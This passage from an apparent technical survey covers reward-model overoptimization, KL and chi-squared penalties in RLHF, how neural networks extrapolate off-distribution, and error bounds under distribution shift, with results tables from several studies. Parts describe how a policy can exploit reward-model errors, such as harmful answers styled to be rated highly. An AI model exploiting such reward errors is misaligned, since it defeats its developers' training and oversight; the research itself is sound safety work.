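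RLHF usually penalizes the KL divergence between the new policy's actions and the base policy's, averaged over the situations the new policy reaches. For a chatbot that answers once, this is equivalent to penalizing divergence in occupancy, but over many steps the two can differ greatly. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based on actions alone can give a general guarantee like theirs.

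They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
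| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

Without a penalty, the optimized policy was much worse than the base policy every time. Measuring the shift by occupancy made a large difference in the last environment and for glucose. The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weaker. In the chatbot experiment, the gap between them was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, and for the pandemic, a KL penalty on the situations reached did best, at −10.2. The results also use each method's best penalty weight, which a developer who can't observe the true reward would have trouble finding.

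### When low training error does not mean low regret

Developers normally check a reward model by its average error on held-out data. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low average error guarantees that the policy trained on the reward model will be good. They measure regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution $D$ safe if every reward model with average error at most $\epsilon$ on $D$ leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit $L$. (The error is a fraction of the range of true rewards.)

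The first answer is encouraging. If $D$ gives positive probability to every combination of situation and action, some $\epsilon$ is small enough. A sufficient condition is

$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of returns}}{\text{range of rewards}}\cdot D_{\min}\cdot L,$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate at which later rewards count less, a return is a policy's total discounted reward, and $D_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest combination. The condition is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best possible.

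In practice, $D_{\min}$ makes the requirement extremely strict. For a single prompt with one response, the first two factors come to about 0.7. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and the regret limit is 0.1, the average error must be below 0.00000007. It must be this small because all of the error could fall on the rarest response, where it would be a million times the average. A language model can write many responses far rarer than one in a million.

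For a fixed $\epsilon$, one bad policy can make the data unsafe. Suppose a policy has regret of at least $L$, and everything it does has a total probability below $\epsilon$ in the data. A reward model can then give this policy's behaviour the top score and be correct everywhere else, which keeps the average error below $\epsilon$. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. Training data will almost never contain a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space, so the reward model could rate such answers highly without noticeably increasing its error.

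Collecting different data may not help. If several bad policies never do the same thing in the same situation, their probabilities in the data add up to at most 1. So if there are at least $1/\epsilon$ of them, at least one has a probability of $\epsilon$ or less. With $\epsilon=1\%$, a hundred such policies, each with its own style of harmful answer, are enough to make every data distribution unsafe.

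A penalty for leaving a reference policy doesn't remove the problem if the penalty's form and weight stay fixed. If the worst policy's responses have a low enough total probability under the data distribution, some reward model with a small average error still leads to high regret. This is compatible with the guarantee from correlation, because a chi-squared penalty measured from the data distribution changes with that distribution. A policy confined to responses with total probability $\delta$ under the data distribution has a chi-squared divergence from it of at least $1/\delta-1$, so the penalty grows as those responses become rarer.

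These statements describe the worst reward model that fits the data, and Fluri and colleagues say that deep learning often does better than the worst case. How often training produces a reward model that bad is an open question.

Low error does give low regret under two other conditions. If the reward error is at most $\eta$ on every possible response, the response with the highest score has a true reward within $2\eta$ of the best. Or the developer can limit how far the policy moves. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between average learned and average true reward under the new policy by

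$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2(Q\Vert D)}\;\times\;\text{root-mean-square reward error on }D.$$

The extra 1 appears because the bound covers the whole average error under Q, not only its change. The first factor is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses, so a developer can see which change matters more. The paper's full bound has two more terms. One accounts for testing on a limited number of prompts and responses, and shrinks with more tests. The other accounts for the common practice of clipping extreme values when estimating KL, and more tests don't reduce it.

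Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.05. If the reward data come from the base policy and the prompts don't change, the bound for best-of-16 is $2.87\times0.05$, or 0.14. The factor multiplying the error grows roughly as $\sqrt{n/2}$ for best-of-$n$. For best-of-1,000 the bound is 1.1, which is useless because no error can exceed 1. People's comparisons also don't directly reveal the root-mean-square error, as Tang, Chen and He acknowledge.

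Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive a regret bound for best-of-$n$ that doesn't deteriorate with $n$:

$$\text{Regret}\le\eta\Big(\sqrt{C_{\hat r}}+\sqrt{C_r}\Big)+2R\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\Big(1+\frac{C_{\hat r}-1}{n}\Big)}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the largest reward error on any response, $R$ is the maximum reward, and regret is in units of reward. $C_{\hat r}$ is 1 divided by the base policy's probability of writing a response with the highest learned reward, and $C_r$ is the same for the true reward. This result contrasts with a 2025 result by Huang and colleagues, in which best-of-$n$ gets worse at large $n$ for a given average error. The two results don't conflict, since a limit on the largest error is a much stronger assumption than a limit on the average.

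The bound is loose. If both probabilities are 1%, the first term is $20\eta$ and the second exceeds $R$ until $n$ passes about 150. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ returns the highest-scoring response, and the direct argument gives a bound of $2\eta$ for that response.

The bound is more useful for soft best-of-$n$, which picks one of the $n$ responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be chosen. This version of the bound replaces $\eta$ with a measure closer to an average error and adds a term for failing to pick the best response. In a small experiment, Aminian and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter language model to generate responses and another language model to judge their true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large $n$, but it fell less with soft best-of-$n$.

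### Measured curves

The best-known measurements of this decline come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and recorded the gold score. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold scores followed

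$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting score at four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and the return comes at about 7.4 times its KL.

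Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL as those of smaller policies. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

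A fitted curve like this describes the policies that one training method found with one family of reward models. It is not a worst-case bound, because other policies at the same KL can be much worse. Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats and raises a normally distributed gold score if the proxy is reasonable, but some other policy at that KL would lower the score by 1.92 standard deviations. KL alone also doesn't determine the result, since the two methods produced different curves and reinforcement learning needed far more KL for the same gain.

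The theory does limit the shape of the fitted curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so if the scores have Gaussian-like tails, no policy can gain more than $\sqrt2\,d$. The reinforcement-learning formula has infinite slope at $d=0$, so it must fail there, as the paper acknowledges.

Independent Gaussian noise can't explain the decline. If the proxy is the true reward plus such noise, selecting for a high score raises both parts in proportion to their variances, so the true reward keeps rising. The same holds whenever the two rewards are jointly normal and positively correlated. The correlation must therefore break down among high-scoring responses. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is dependence between the error and the true reward, though they don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in the reward models of the 2022 experiments.

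*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the curves to methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

The 2022 experiments left open how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\,\mathrm{KL}\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In their model, every response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. They prove that no policy can gain more than

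$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The KL part is the bound derived earlier, applied to the true reward. For the data part, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than choosing the best of those $2pM$, and the expected maximum of that many Gaussian draws grows as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Explicit constructions of data sets and policies come within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy labels.

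Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They report that the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in $M$. Under this law, if KL is not the limit, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about a quarter.

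Under this law, the KL a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which changes the advice on how far to optimize. The formula gives the most a policy could gain from the data, so it levels off where the 2022 curves turn down, and it doesn't bound the harm from optimizing past that point. The model also assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, but real reward models generalize to new responses, sometimes wrongly.

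## Neural networks on inputs ever farther from their training data

A neural network has to extrapolate when its inputs move away from its training data, as when a reward model scores an unfamiliar kind of response. In one account of what happens then, the network's output keeps changing at a constant rate, so squared error eventually grows quadratically with distance. In the other, the output drifts toward the best constant guess, so the loss levels off. Both describe what trained networks tend to do, and neither gives an upper bound on the loss.

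### Linear extrapolation

Take a network of rectified linear units, start at an input $x_0$ and move a distance $t$ in a fixed direction $v$, so that the input is $x_0+tv$. Units switch on and off along the way, but a finite network can do this only a finite number of times. Beyond the last switch the network is linear, so its output is exactly

$$f(x_0+tv)=a+bt.$$

Xu and colleagues described this behaviour in 2021. The slope $b$ is the output the same network would give for the input $v$ if all its constant terms (biases) were removed, because the biases become negligible compared with $t$.

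If the correct output $y$ stays within fixed limits, the squared error $(a+bt-y)^2$ grows like $b^2t^2$, so doubling a large distance roughly quadruples the loss. If $y$ follows a parabola, the squared error grows as the fourth power of distance, as it did earlier for the straight line fitted to a parabola. If $y$ is linear along the ray with slope $b$, the error stays bounded.

For example, suppose the correct output is $x$ for inputs between −1 and 1 and stays at 1 for all larger inputs. A network trained on inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 outputs $x$ everywhere, a function that two rectified units can compute. The best constant guess for the training data is 0.

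| Input | Correct output | Squared error of the network | Squared error of guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

Beyond an input of 2, a developer would do better to ignore the input altogether.

In a classifier, the score for each class becomes linear in the distance $t$. As $t$ grows, the classifier's confidence in the class with the largest slope approaches 100%. The error on a single input cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic loss can grow without limit. If a wrong class's score rises by 2 more per unit of distance than the right class's, the loss after ten units is about 20 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for giving two classes equal probability.

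### Drift toward the best constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of an image. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions became more like one another and approached the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would minimize the average training loss if the network could not see the input at all:

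$$f^*_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{c}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(c,y_i).$$

The constant prediction with the lowest training loss is the average training output for squared error, and the list of class frequencies in the training data for logarithmic loss. When a network predicts both a mean and a standard deviation, the best constant prediction is the mean and standard deviation of all training outputs, so the network's predictions become less certain as they revert to it.

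The loss curve then levels off near the loss of a constant predictor. With ten equally common classes in training, a network that has fully reverted to the constant prediction gives each class a probability of 10%, and its logarithmic loss is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, whatever the mix of classes in deployment. If the training classes are unequal, the level depends on the deployment mix. For example, if 99% of training patients were healthy, the constant prediction has a loss of 0.01 nats on a healthy patient and 4.6 on a sick one, so the curve levels off near 4.6 nats if all patients in deployment are sick.

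The loss can rise above this level before settling there. Suppose a ten-class network classifies only 40% of shifted images correctly but still assigns 95% probability to its predicted class and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. Its average loss is then 3.1 nats, which falls to 2.3 as its predictions become less confident.

Reversion is also weak evidence about the error rate. A network that assigns a probability of 11% to the right class and slightly less than 10% to each of the others has almost reverted, but it still chooses correctly.

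#### The experiments

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions:

| Data | Shift |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | Artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Other renditions of the same objects, and sketches |
| OfficeHome, two BREEDS sets (objects and animals) | Natural |
| Skin lesions | Natural |
| Faces (UTKFace) | Artificial |
| Amazon reviews | Natural |

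The image networks were convolutional (ResNet or VGG), and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer. Some networks predicted classes, others a continuous quantity with its uncertainty, and others the reward for each possible decision.

To measure the shift, Kang and colleagues trained a deliberately weak model to tell the training inputs from the test inputs. Their score is the average probability it gives to a test input being a test input, which is 0.5 if the two sets look identical and 1 if the model separates them perfectly. For an ideal discriminator, this score is

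$$\frac12+\frac14\sum\frac{(p-q)^2}{p+q},$$

so it is a divergence in disguise and depends only on how much P and Q overlap. An ideal discriminator would give the slightly darkened photographs a score of 1. A weak one can miss subtle differences, which allows the score to rise gradually.

The predictions moved closer to the optimal constant as this score rose, and the trend was fairly consistent across losses, architectures and types of shift. The experiment measured the distance between the predictions and the constant, not the loss directly. Kang and colleagues did not fit a formula to the trend, and the shifts came from existing or constructed test sets. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs. A worst-case curve includes such inputs, so reversion to the constant can't serve as a guarantee.

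#### The mechanism

Each layer multiplies its input features by a weight matrix and adds a bias. According to the proposed explanation, a trained network's weights respond strongly to a few combinations of features, and training inputs mostly produce those combinations. Unfamiliar inputs produce other combinations, so less of the signal gets through each layer. If each of three layers passes on half as much as it would for a training input, only an eighth remains, and the biases largely determine the output.

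To test the other part of the explanation, what the biases produce on their own, Kang and colleagues set the signal to zero at a late layer. The output was close to the optimal constant. They checked the rest of the explanation on a four-layer network for handwritten digits and a ResNet for CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the images, the signal in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions the weights respond to. These measurements support the mechanism for those two networks, but they are correlations within trained models and don't show that reversion would disappear if the signal were restored.

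The networks that predict a standard deviation predicted a larger one on unfamiliar inputs. A rival explanation, that unfamiliar inputs make all outputs smaller, would explain why a classifier becomes less confident but not why the predicted standard deviation increased.

#### Choosing the constant

A developer can choose the loss so that the constant output a network reverts to is a safe decision. Kang and colleagues let a network name a class or abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming a class with frequency $p$ has an average reward of $p-4(1-p)=5p-4$, or −3.5 if there are ten equally common classes, so a network that reverts to these averages abstains. They report that this worked surprisingly well on shifted inputs. It would fail if one class made up more than 80% of the training data, because always naming that class would then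 have a positive average reward.

### When each account applies

The two accounts mostly describe different ways of being far from the data. Linear extrapolation concerns inputs that grow without limit in one direction, such as a price or a temperature beyond its historical range. Rotating an image of a digit, by contrast, hardly changes the input's overall size but changes which features it activates. Images can't move far in one direction because pixel values have a fixed range, and text has no such direction because it consists of words from a fixed vocabulary.

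Kang and colleagues also study reversion mathematically, in networks of rectified units without biases and with inputs of length at most 1. In such a network, multiplying an input by 10 multiplies the output by 10. The output therefore can't revert along a ray unless it is zero there, so the limit on input length is essential to any such result.

Both effects can occur in one network. If an unfamiliar direction $v$ produces little signal, the slope $b$ is small, and the output stays near the constant for some distance before the linear term dominates. With a slope of 0.01, moving ten units changes the output by 0.1, and moving a thousand units changes it by 10.

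How the loss grows also depends on the network's architecture. Layer normalization, which is standard in transformers, rescales the features of each input to a fixed spread. If a network applies it to features that grow in proportion to the input, the output along a ray approaches a constant instead of a straight line. The loss then levels off, but possibly at a high value, because that constant may not be the best one. Kang and colleagues write that they don't yet have a complete account of when a developer can rely on reversion.

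### Telling harmful shift from mere distance

If a model's confidence falls with its accuracy, a developer might detect the drop in accuracy without labels. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) tests this idea on prior-fitted networks, a type of foundation model for tables of data. Researchers train such a network once, on millions of synthetic tables. It then receives a new table with known labels as part of its input and predicts the labels of further rows without retraining. In training, the labelled rows and the rows to predict always come from the same source, so the network isn't trained to handle a shift between them.

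A test that compares only the inputs raises an alarm for any sufficiently large change. Some changes are benign, because the inputs look different but the predictions stay accurate. The method of Nguyen and colleagues, called CALD, looks for harm instead:

1. Set aside some labelled rows from the original distribution, called the anchor.
2. Take a batch of unlabelled rows and record the network's predictions for them.
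3. Briefly retrain the last part of the network to stay correct on the anchor while contradicting its own predictions on the batch.
4. Raise an alarm if the loss on the anchor ends up unusually low compared with the same procedure on batches known to be unshifted.

The reasoning is that the two goals conflict on familiar rows. The network is confident about those rows for the same reasons that it is right about the anchor, so contradicting its own predictions on them also makes it less accurate on the anchor. On a harmful batch the network is uncertain, so it can change its predictions with little effect on the anchor. This fits the drift toward uncertain predictions that Kang and colleagues observed. If confidence kept growing with distance from the training data, as linear extrapolation predicts, that would undermine this part of the argument.

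Nguyen and colleagues prove that the anchor loss is lower on average for a shifted batch when the shift is severe enough, roughly when total variation approaches 1. They estimated the theorem's condition on ten benchmarks, and none satisfied it. But the conflict between the two goals was still weaker for the shifted data on nine of the ten, so the mechanism seems to operate well outside the cases the proof covers.

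A separate result bounds the false-alarm rate at $\alpha+1/(K+1)$, where $K$ is the number of unshifted calibration batches and $\alpha$ is the nominal rate. With 99 batches and a nominal rate of 5%, the false-alarm rate is at most 6%. This guarantee holds only if the settings are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover the main comparison, where the authors chose the learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted.

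The CALD paper reports that, on 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and gave a better balance on benign ones. It also reports that CALD's signal grew with the harm a shift caused and not with the shift's size, but it supports this claim only with experiments.

### Measured loss against measured distance

Five other studies measured both the distance and the loss. None searched for the most harmful shift at each distance, so their results lie on or below the worst-case curve. The studies also covered too few distances, or too narrow a range, to distinguish a quadratic curve from one that later levels off.

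#### Climate emulators

Climate models are slow, so researchers train networks to imitate the parts that take the most computation, such as the effect of clouds too small for the model's grid. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained seven architectures on simulated weather from one season and tested them on the other three, so the distribution shifts were the simulation's own seasonal changes. They trained each architecture from three random starts for each of four regions and four training seasons, which gave 336 models and 1,008 tests.

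Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so the study divides each model's error by the error of the same architecture trained on the test season. A ratio of 2 means the shift doubled the error. The ratio serves the same purpose as excess loss, but its baseline is a trained model instead of the best possible one.

The measure of distance is the energy distance,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert,$$

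where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from one season and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the other. It compares distances between the seasons with distances within them. Unlike the divergences, it keeps growing after two distributions have separated.

The logarithm of the error ratio rose with energy distance in every grouping, but the relation was loose:

| Grouping | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
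|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.45 (northern tropics) | 0.57 (northern mid-latitudes) |
| Physical process | 0.32 (heat and moisture) | 0.54 (rain, snow and wind) |
| Training season | 0.21 (September to November) | 0.48 (December to February) |
| Architecture | 0.34 (U-Net) | 0.54 (encoder-decoder LSTM) |

A correlation of 0.57 means that a straight line accounts for about a third of the variation, and one of 0.21 for about 4%. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues draw best-fit lines but report only the correlations, so the study doesn't establish a linear law. One reason to doubt such a law is that, as new cases are mixed in, the energy distance grows as the square of their share, as chi-squared does, so the loss would rise as the square root of that distance.

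Some of the scatter has a physical explanation. Models trained on northern winter predict radiation better in spring than in autumn, even though spring is farther from winter by the measured distance. One quantity they predict, the heat radiation reaching the ground, depends mainly on the air's temperature and humidity, which are closer to winter values in spring than in autumn. A distance computed over all inputs also counts differences that don't affect the output.

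In other cases the shift reduced the error. Models trained on autumn data predicted changes in summer clouds better than models trained on summer data, because the autumn data covered nearly the whole summer range and also included more extreme cases.

How fast the loss grew with shift also depended on the form of the model. Physical equations for surface radiation with 38 adjustable parameters lost the least accuracy when the season changed, but they were the least accurate on the season they were fitted to. Networks that, like the equations, had separate parts for clear and cloudy skies were more robust than ordinary networks, and more accurate than the equations on the season they were trained on.

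The study used seasons as a stand-in for climate change. To test whether this works, it trained up to 200 small networks per region to predict rainfall. In three of the four regions, networks with lower error across seasons also tended to have lower error when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. This supports ranking models by their seasonal performance, but it does not show how much their errors will grow as the climate changes.

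#### Industrial simulations

In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) study networks that replace slow engineering simulations. The four tasks are rolling hot metal, bending metal sheets, designing the rotor of an electric motor and designing a heat sink. For each task, they divided the range of the most important parameter, such as a thickness, into training and testing parts, with an easy, a medium and a hard split. The shifts are therefore constructed but not adversarial.

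Setinek and colleagues measure shift by computing the proxy A-distance on the simulation outputs. This distance usually equals $2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier that tries to tell the two sets apart. It ranges from 0 to 2, and for an ideal classifier it is twice the total variation distance. For the heat sink it rises from 0.77 to 1.77 to 1.995 on the hard split, which is so close to the maximum that an even harder split could barely increase it.

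They plot error against difficulty only for hot rolling, where error rose with each increase in difficulty, and they don't fit a formula to it. For the medium split, their results for all four tasks can be compared. The last two columns give the error on the test range divided by the error on the training range, for two architectures with no correction for the shift.

| Task | Distance | PointNet | Transolver |
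|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | 0.31 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Sheet metal | 0.93 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Hot rolling | 1.765 | 8.7 | 34 |
| Heat sink | 1.767 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

The paper reports that larger distances go with larger gaps in error, but the table shows this only roughly. Hot rolling and the heat sink have nearly the same distance, yet the shift multiplied Transolver's error by 34 for hot rolling and by 2.5 for the heat sink. The choice of network can matter as much as the task. On hot rolling, the two networks had similar errors on the training range, 0.035 and 0.028, but errors of 0.31 and 0.94 on the test range.

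#### Images with known class probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability that a real photograph belongs to each class. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating images with normalizing flows, which can also compute the images' exact probabilities. They trained the flows on pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, then treated the flows as the true source of the data.

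Each network trained on 5,000 images with classes of unequal size or added noise, and was tested on the same 2,000 clean images with classes of equal size. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values between −1 and 1.

| Training data | Error on data like the training data | Error on clean, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, clean | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Classes in proportions 70/20/10 | 1.2% | 2.6% |
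| Noise 0.05 | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| Noise 0.10 | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Noise 0.15 | 2.0% | 23.1% |

Training on the most unequal classes raised the error by less than 0.3 points compared with balanced training. Training with noise of 0.10 raised it by about 2 points, and with noise of 0.15 by about 21. The last figure is the average of three runs with a standard deviation of 13 points, so networks trained the same way on the same kind of data differed greatly. All of them classified noisy images well but failed on images without noise.

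The bounds for reweighted cases apply to the unequal classes, because only the class proportions differ between training and testing. The rarest class becomes 3.3 times as common, so an error of 1.2% can rise to at most 4.0%, apart from sampling error. The measured error was 2.6%. For the same change, KL(Q‖P) is 0.32 nats, and the KL bound allows an error of about 18%.

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters much more than its size. They report that noise and class imbalance had comparable KL divergences but very different effects, and that a linear fit on KL explained only 4% of the variation in accuracy. But according to the appendix, they computed KL from the class proportions alone. Adding noise to balanced classes leaves this KL at zero, so the poor fit was unavoidable. The actual divergence is probably enormous, since the noise changes all of the nearly 200,000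 pixel values in each image. The experiment does show that a small change in class proportions does little harm, but it doesn't compare two shifts of equal size.

#### Traffic signals

Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a traffic-light controller in a simulation of a junction in Orem, Utah. The training traffic came from one morning hour with 3,978 vehicles. They divided the vehicles into eight groups by movement, such as turning left from the north, and measured shift as the largest change in any single group's share. This formula differs from the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

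Three other hours from the same day provide observed shifts. Travel time rose from 74 seconds in the training hour to 221 seconds in the hour at a distance of 0.032. The other two hours have almost the same distance, 0.067 and 0.069, but travel times of 315 and 635 seconds. The hours also differed in the number of vehicles, which the distance does not measure.

The controller was therefore tested on 91 artificial scenarios, which combined seven divisions of the traffic with 13 volumes. On average, an increase of 0.02 in the distance raised travel time by 42%, and 500 more vehicles raised it by 76%. Heavier traffic raises travel time under any controller, so part of the 76% is not excess loss. But in a separate test, the controller also performed worse with fewer vehicles than in training, which suggests that it had adapted to the morning's volume.

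Tonguz and Taschin describe the relation between distance and performance as linear, but they report no goodness of fit for it. The straight lines they fitted, one for each distance, relate performance to the number of vehicles. The slope could also be wrong by a factor of five, because the distances of the seven divisions range from 0 to 0.6 in the account of the experiment but from 0 to 0.12 in the appendix. They acknowledge that the relation would not be linear if distance were measured by adding up the changes in all eight shares. By that measure, the total change at 0.02 is half the total change at 0.12.

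#### Interference with satellite navigation

*Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (Baweja, 2026) tests 13 detectors of jamming, false signals and reflected signals in satellite navigation. The main experiment uses synthetic data and creates the shift by weakening the interference. The loss is the fall in AUC, which here measures how well a detector ranks interference above normal signals.

| Strength of the interference | Average fall in AUC |
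|---|---|
| 80% | 0.002 |
| 60% | 0.010 |
| 40% | 0.019 |
| 20% | 0.064 |

The last step added more than the other three together. The rank correlation between the shift and the fall averaged 0.50 over 52 combinations of detector and type of interference, and was positive in 42. Baweja fits a straight line to each combination but calls the result a trend, not a law. The rise is unsurprising, because weak interference is harder for any detector to find.

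Detectors that learned from all five available measurements lost 0.013 on average, while those that learned from only one lost 0.033. A regression using each detector's scores on unshifted data explained 47% of the variation in these losses among detectors not used to fit it.

Field recordings gave weaker support. In a large outdoor test campaign, the same kind of regression explained 11% of the variation when the receiver went from standing still to moving, and it did not carry over to new types of interference. In recordings of a false signal at several power levels, detectors calibrated at the lowest power lost up to 0.22 in AUC at higher powers. A harder task could explain the loss on synthetic data but not this one, since a stronger false signal would seem easier to detect.

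## Error bounds tested on trained models under real shifts

Developers often have plenty of unlabeled data from deployment. A hospital, for example, can collect X-rays from a new scanner long before anyone confirms the diagnoses. The data show how the inputs have changed, and several methods use this information to bound the error rate, which can't be measured without labels. Researchers have tested some of these bounds on shifts whose size they didn't set in advance, whereas Weber and colleagues built every shift themselves for their certificates.

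### The Ben-David bound

Most of this work starts from *A theory of learning from different domains*, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. Let $e_P(h)$ and $e_Q(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the training and deployment distributions. Then

$$e_Q(h)\le e_P(h)+\tfrac12 d(P,Q)+\lambda.$$

The divergence $d$ depends on the model class. Take two models from the class and compare how often they disagree on P with how often they disagree on Q. Half the divergence is the largest gap that any pair can produce:

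$$\tfrac12 d(P,Q)=\sup_{g,g'}\big|e_Q(g,g')-e_P(g,g')\big|,$$

where $e_Q(g,g')$ is the probability under Q that $g$ and $g'$ give different answers. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error, $e_P(g)+e_Q(g)$, that any single model in the class achieves on the two distributions.

The proof compares $h$ with the model $g^*$ that attains this lowest total. Whenever $h$ is wrong, either $g^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $e_Q(h)\le e_Q(g^*)+e_Q(h,g^*)$. Their disagreement on Q exceeds their disagreement on P by at most $\tfrac12d$. They can disagree on a case from P only if one of them is wrong, so $e_P(h,g^*)\le e_P(h)+e_P(g^*)$. Combining the three inequalities gives the bound.

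The divergence compares two distributions only on the regions where two models can disagree, so it does not reflect any other difference between them. Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each model answers "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it. If the interval is divided into 100 equal bins, with P uniform on the odd-numbered bins and Q uniform on the even-numbered ones, then P and Q never produce the same input, and total variation is 1. But two threshold models disagree only between their thresholds, and the probability of any such stretch differs by at most 0.02 between P and Q, so half the divergence is 0.02.

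For a fixed $\lambda$, the bound grows linearly in $d$ because $d$ is a difference between probabilities. If a share $t$ of deployed cases comes from a new distribution N, then $d(P,Q_t)=t\,d(P,N)$, as with total variation. But $\lambda$ can change as the new cases become more common, so the whole bound may not be linear in $t$.

Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without labels from Q. In the example with bins, suppose the correct answer under P is "yes" for inputs above 0.5. If the same rule holds under Q, $\lambda$ is 0 and a model that is perfect on P has at most 2% error on Q. If the correct answers under Q are reversed, $\lambda$ is about 1 and the same model is always wrong. The unlabelled inputs are identical in both cases.

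For deep networks, even the divergence term, which needs no labels, is usually too large. A flexible class can contain two networks that agree on nearly all training inputs and disagree on nearly all deployment inputs, if some feature distinguishes the two sets. Half the divergence is then close to 1, so the bound allows an error of almost 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, add that the divergence is often intractable to compute because it requires a search over all pairs of models. They also note that the divergence accounts for the worst model in the class, although a developer needs a bound for only one model.

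The proxy A-distance, which Setinek and colleagues measured in their engineering simulations, requires only one classifier but has the same problem. A value near its maximum of 2 is enough by itself to make a bound of this form allow every possible error.

### A critic that disagrees on the new data

Rosenfeld and Garg keep the idea of comparing disagreements but fix one member of the pair. For a trained model $h$ and any other labelling $g$, they define the disagreement discrepancy

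$$\Delta(h,g)=e_Q(h,g)-e_P(h,g).$$

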